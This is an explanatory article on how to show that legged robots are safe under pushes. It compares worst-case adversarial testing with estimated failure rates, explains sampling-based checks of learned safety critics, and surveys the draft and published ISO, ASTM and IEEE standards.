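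An upright robot counts as unsafe if an obstacle hits it. The same approach could cover contact between a quadruped's leg and a person, but the robot would need sensors that detect people, and the designer would have to assume limits on how people might move. Those limits are harder to justify than a limit on force, because people can trip, run or reach out to touch the robot.

### The case for covering every push

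Nguyen and colleagues back up their comparison with lifts by calling the operational design domain a "social contract" between a robot's operator and the public. If a machine fails within its stated limits, its designers have broken a promise to society.

A worst-case promise is easy to enforce. Suppose a robot falls on someone in a warehouse, and its maker had promised that it would be safe under every push up to 50 N on flat ground. An investigator only has to establish how hard the push was and whether the floor was flat. If the maker had instead promised that 99% of runs would be safe, a single fall wouldn't show that the promise was broken. A worst-case promise also doesn't depend on how often each kind of push occurs, which may be unknown for a new machine.

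However, a good score does not prove that a robot will stay upright under the worst possible push, because the learned adversary may not find that push. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn that their method should not be "placed in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system". A company using the robot in a warehouse would need other protection, such as a barrier that keeps people out of the robot's reach.

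### The case for estimating a failure rate

A strict worst-case standard does not distinguish a robot that falls in one in a million of the push sequences it might meet from a robot that falls in one in ten. Both fail, but any buyer would prefer the first. An estimated failure rate would show the difference, and the buyer could weigh it against the consequences of an accident and the risks of sending a person to do the job.

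Zhang and colleagues set a target of this kind in *SafeMind*:

probability that the robot stays safe at all times, given a safe start ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the small probability of failure that the designer will accept. They describe this as a target, not an unconditional guarantee. Their analysis applies while the same feet stay on the ground. When a foot lands or lifts, which happens constantly during walking, they rely on extra safety margins and the robot's low-level controller. They also model disturbances as random noise, which poorly describes a person who keeps pulling in whichever direction the robot is leaning.

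A tester can also estimate the rate by running the robot and counting falls, but showing that falls are rare takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours without a fall, assuming a constant risk. One robot would need nearly three and a half years of continuous operation, and 100 robots would need 300 hours each. The test conditions also have to resemble the robot's future use, because a trial in a dry warehouse in summer is weak evidence of how often the robot will fall on wet floors in winter.

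The company would learn most from running both a worst-case test and a trial under normal conditions. The adversary in a worst-case test can find dangerous situations that would take years to occur by chance, and a trial under normal conditions can measure how often the robot falls in practice. The worst-case test is more useful where someone might push the robot deliberately, because an attacker who finds a rare sequence of pushes can repeat it.

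### Checking learned safety values by sampling

Statistical methods can also check the critic, the network that estimates how safe each state is. Lin and Bansal (2023) propose two such methods in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. Their methods apply to learned reachable tubes, which mark out the states that can lead to failure.

Scenario sampling is the simpler one to picture. The tester draws N states at random from those that the critic rates as safe, simulates what happens from each, and counts the failures. If there are none, the tester can state with confidence 1 − β that no more than a share ε of the region is unsafe, provided that

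(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

For 99.9% confidence that at most 1% is unsafe, this takes 688 runs without a failure. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes 6,905.

A learned critic will usually be wrong about a few states, so requiring no failures may shrink the region until little is left. Lin and Bansal let the tester accept some failures, with a weaker guarantee. With 1,000 samples, for example, the bound on the unsafe share is about 0.7% if none fails and about 1.6% if five fail, both with 99.9% confidence.

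Conformal prediction uses the critic's measured errors to correct its estimates. For each sampled state, the tester subtracts the actual outcome, such as the lowest margin in the simulation, from the critic's estimate. With 999 samples and a target of 99%, the tester sorts these errors and takes the 990th smallest. If this error is 0.03 m, a new state that the critic rates at 0.05 m gets a corrected value of 0.02 m. For a new state drawn in the same way as the samples, the actual outcome has at least a 99% chance of equalling or exceeding the corrected value.

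Lin and Bansal show that the usual form of this method, split conformal prediction, reduces to scenario sampling. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

Both methods assume that the sampled states represent the ones the robot will meet, which is hard to arrange for a quadruped. If the tester draws all 36 numbers at random, no walking robot would reach many of the resulting postures. States recorded during ordinary walks are realistic but include few near-falls. An adversary makes the problem worse because it does not choose states at random. If 1% of the approved region is unsafe, a good adversary will try to push the robot into that 1%.

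The simulated outcomes also depend on which forces are applied and how long each run lasts. If a learned adversary chooses the forces, the result is a guarantee only against that adversary, not against every permitted force. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a run will remain safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias their safety labels.

A filter can also correct its estimates while the robot is running. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), the filter becomes more cautious when its recent predictions have been too optimistic. This guarantees that its bound on the next safety value is wrong in no more than a chosen share of steps, but only on average over a long run, not at each moment. At 100 steps a second, a ten-minute walk has 60,000 steps, so a 1% error rate would allow 600 wrong bounds. If these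 were consecutive, the filter would be wrong for six seconds, long enough for a robot to fall.

### Do safety standards accept a simulated test?

As of 2026, no published ISO standard sets safety requirements specifically for legged robots in industry, so companies have no such standard under which they could use a simulated push test to show that a robot is safe. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

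ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Cutting the power is a common safety measure, but it may make a quadruped collapse on someone. The draft applies to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited. It excludes household robots, robots that a person steers continuously, and hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates.

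The draft covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If a robot were going to work near people who might kick it, the manufacturer would probably have to consider a 200 N kick. In the 50 N test, by contrast, the designer can exclude that kick by setting the force limit below 200 N.

In June 2026 the document was still a committee draft. A project to adopt it as a European standard began on 9 January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The public summary of the draft does not mention test methods, so the final standard might accept simulation as part of the evidence or require physical tests.

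ISO published a standard for legged robots in 2026, ISO 18646-5, but it is about performance. In *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a report for China's state broadcaster, Li Jingjing (2026) calls it the first international standard for such robots and says it covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, along with perception and decision-making. The final draft applies mainly to two-legged, four-legged and many-legged robots. Most of its tests are for the complete machine, and users choose which aspects of performance to test. ISO (2026) excludes "the verification or validation of safety requirements" from the standard's published scope. A good result under it would therefore not show that a robot is safe, even if the test used a physical robot.

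The closest match in subject is *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), a proposal from ASTM, another standards organisation. ASTM began work on it in June 2023 because, it said, no standard existed in this area. Bowen Weng, the lead author of the linear-impactor paper, chairs the subcommittee responsible. In Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* (2023), Weng calls the ability to keep balance under different disturbances a reasonable starting point for the subcommittee's work. But in September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed no active standards, and this proposal was the only one under way.

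More standards are likely to follow, especially for humanoids. Prather reports in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that a study group at the engineering association IEEE has called for new ways to test stability and falling. In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

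Engineers can use the simulated adversary to help choose physical tests. They could take the pushes that toppled the simulated robot, or came closest to toppling it, and have a machine repeat the ones it can reproduce on a real robot. A fall would reveal a fault that the manufacturer could fix before delivery, even if no standard required the test.
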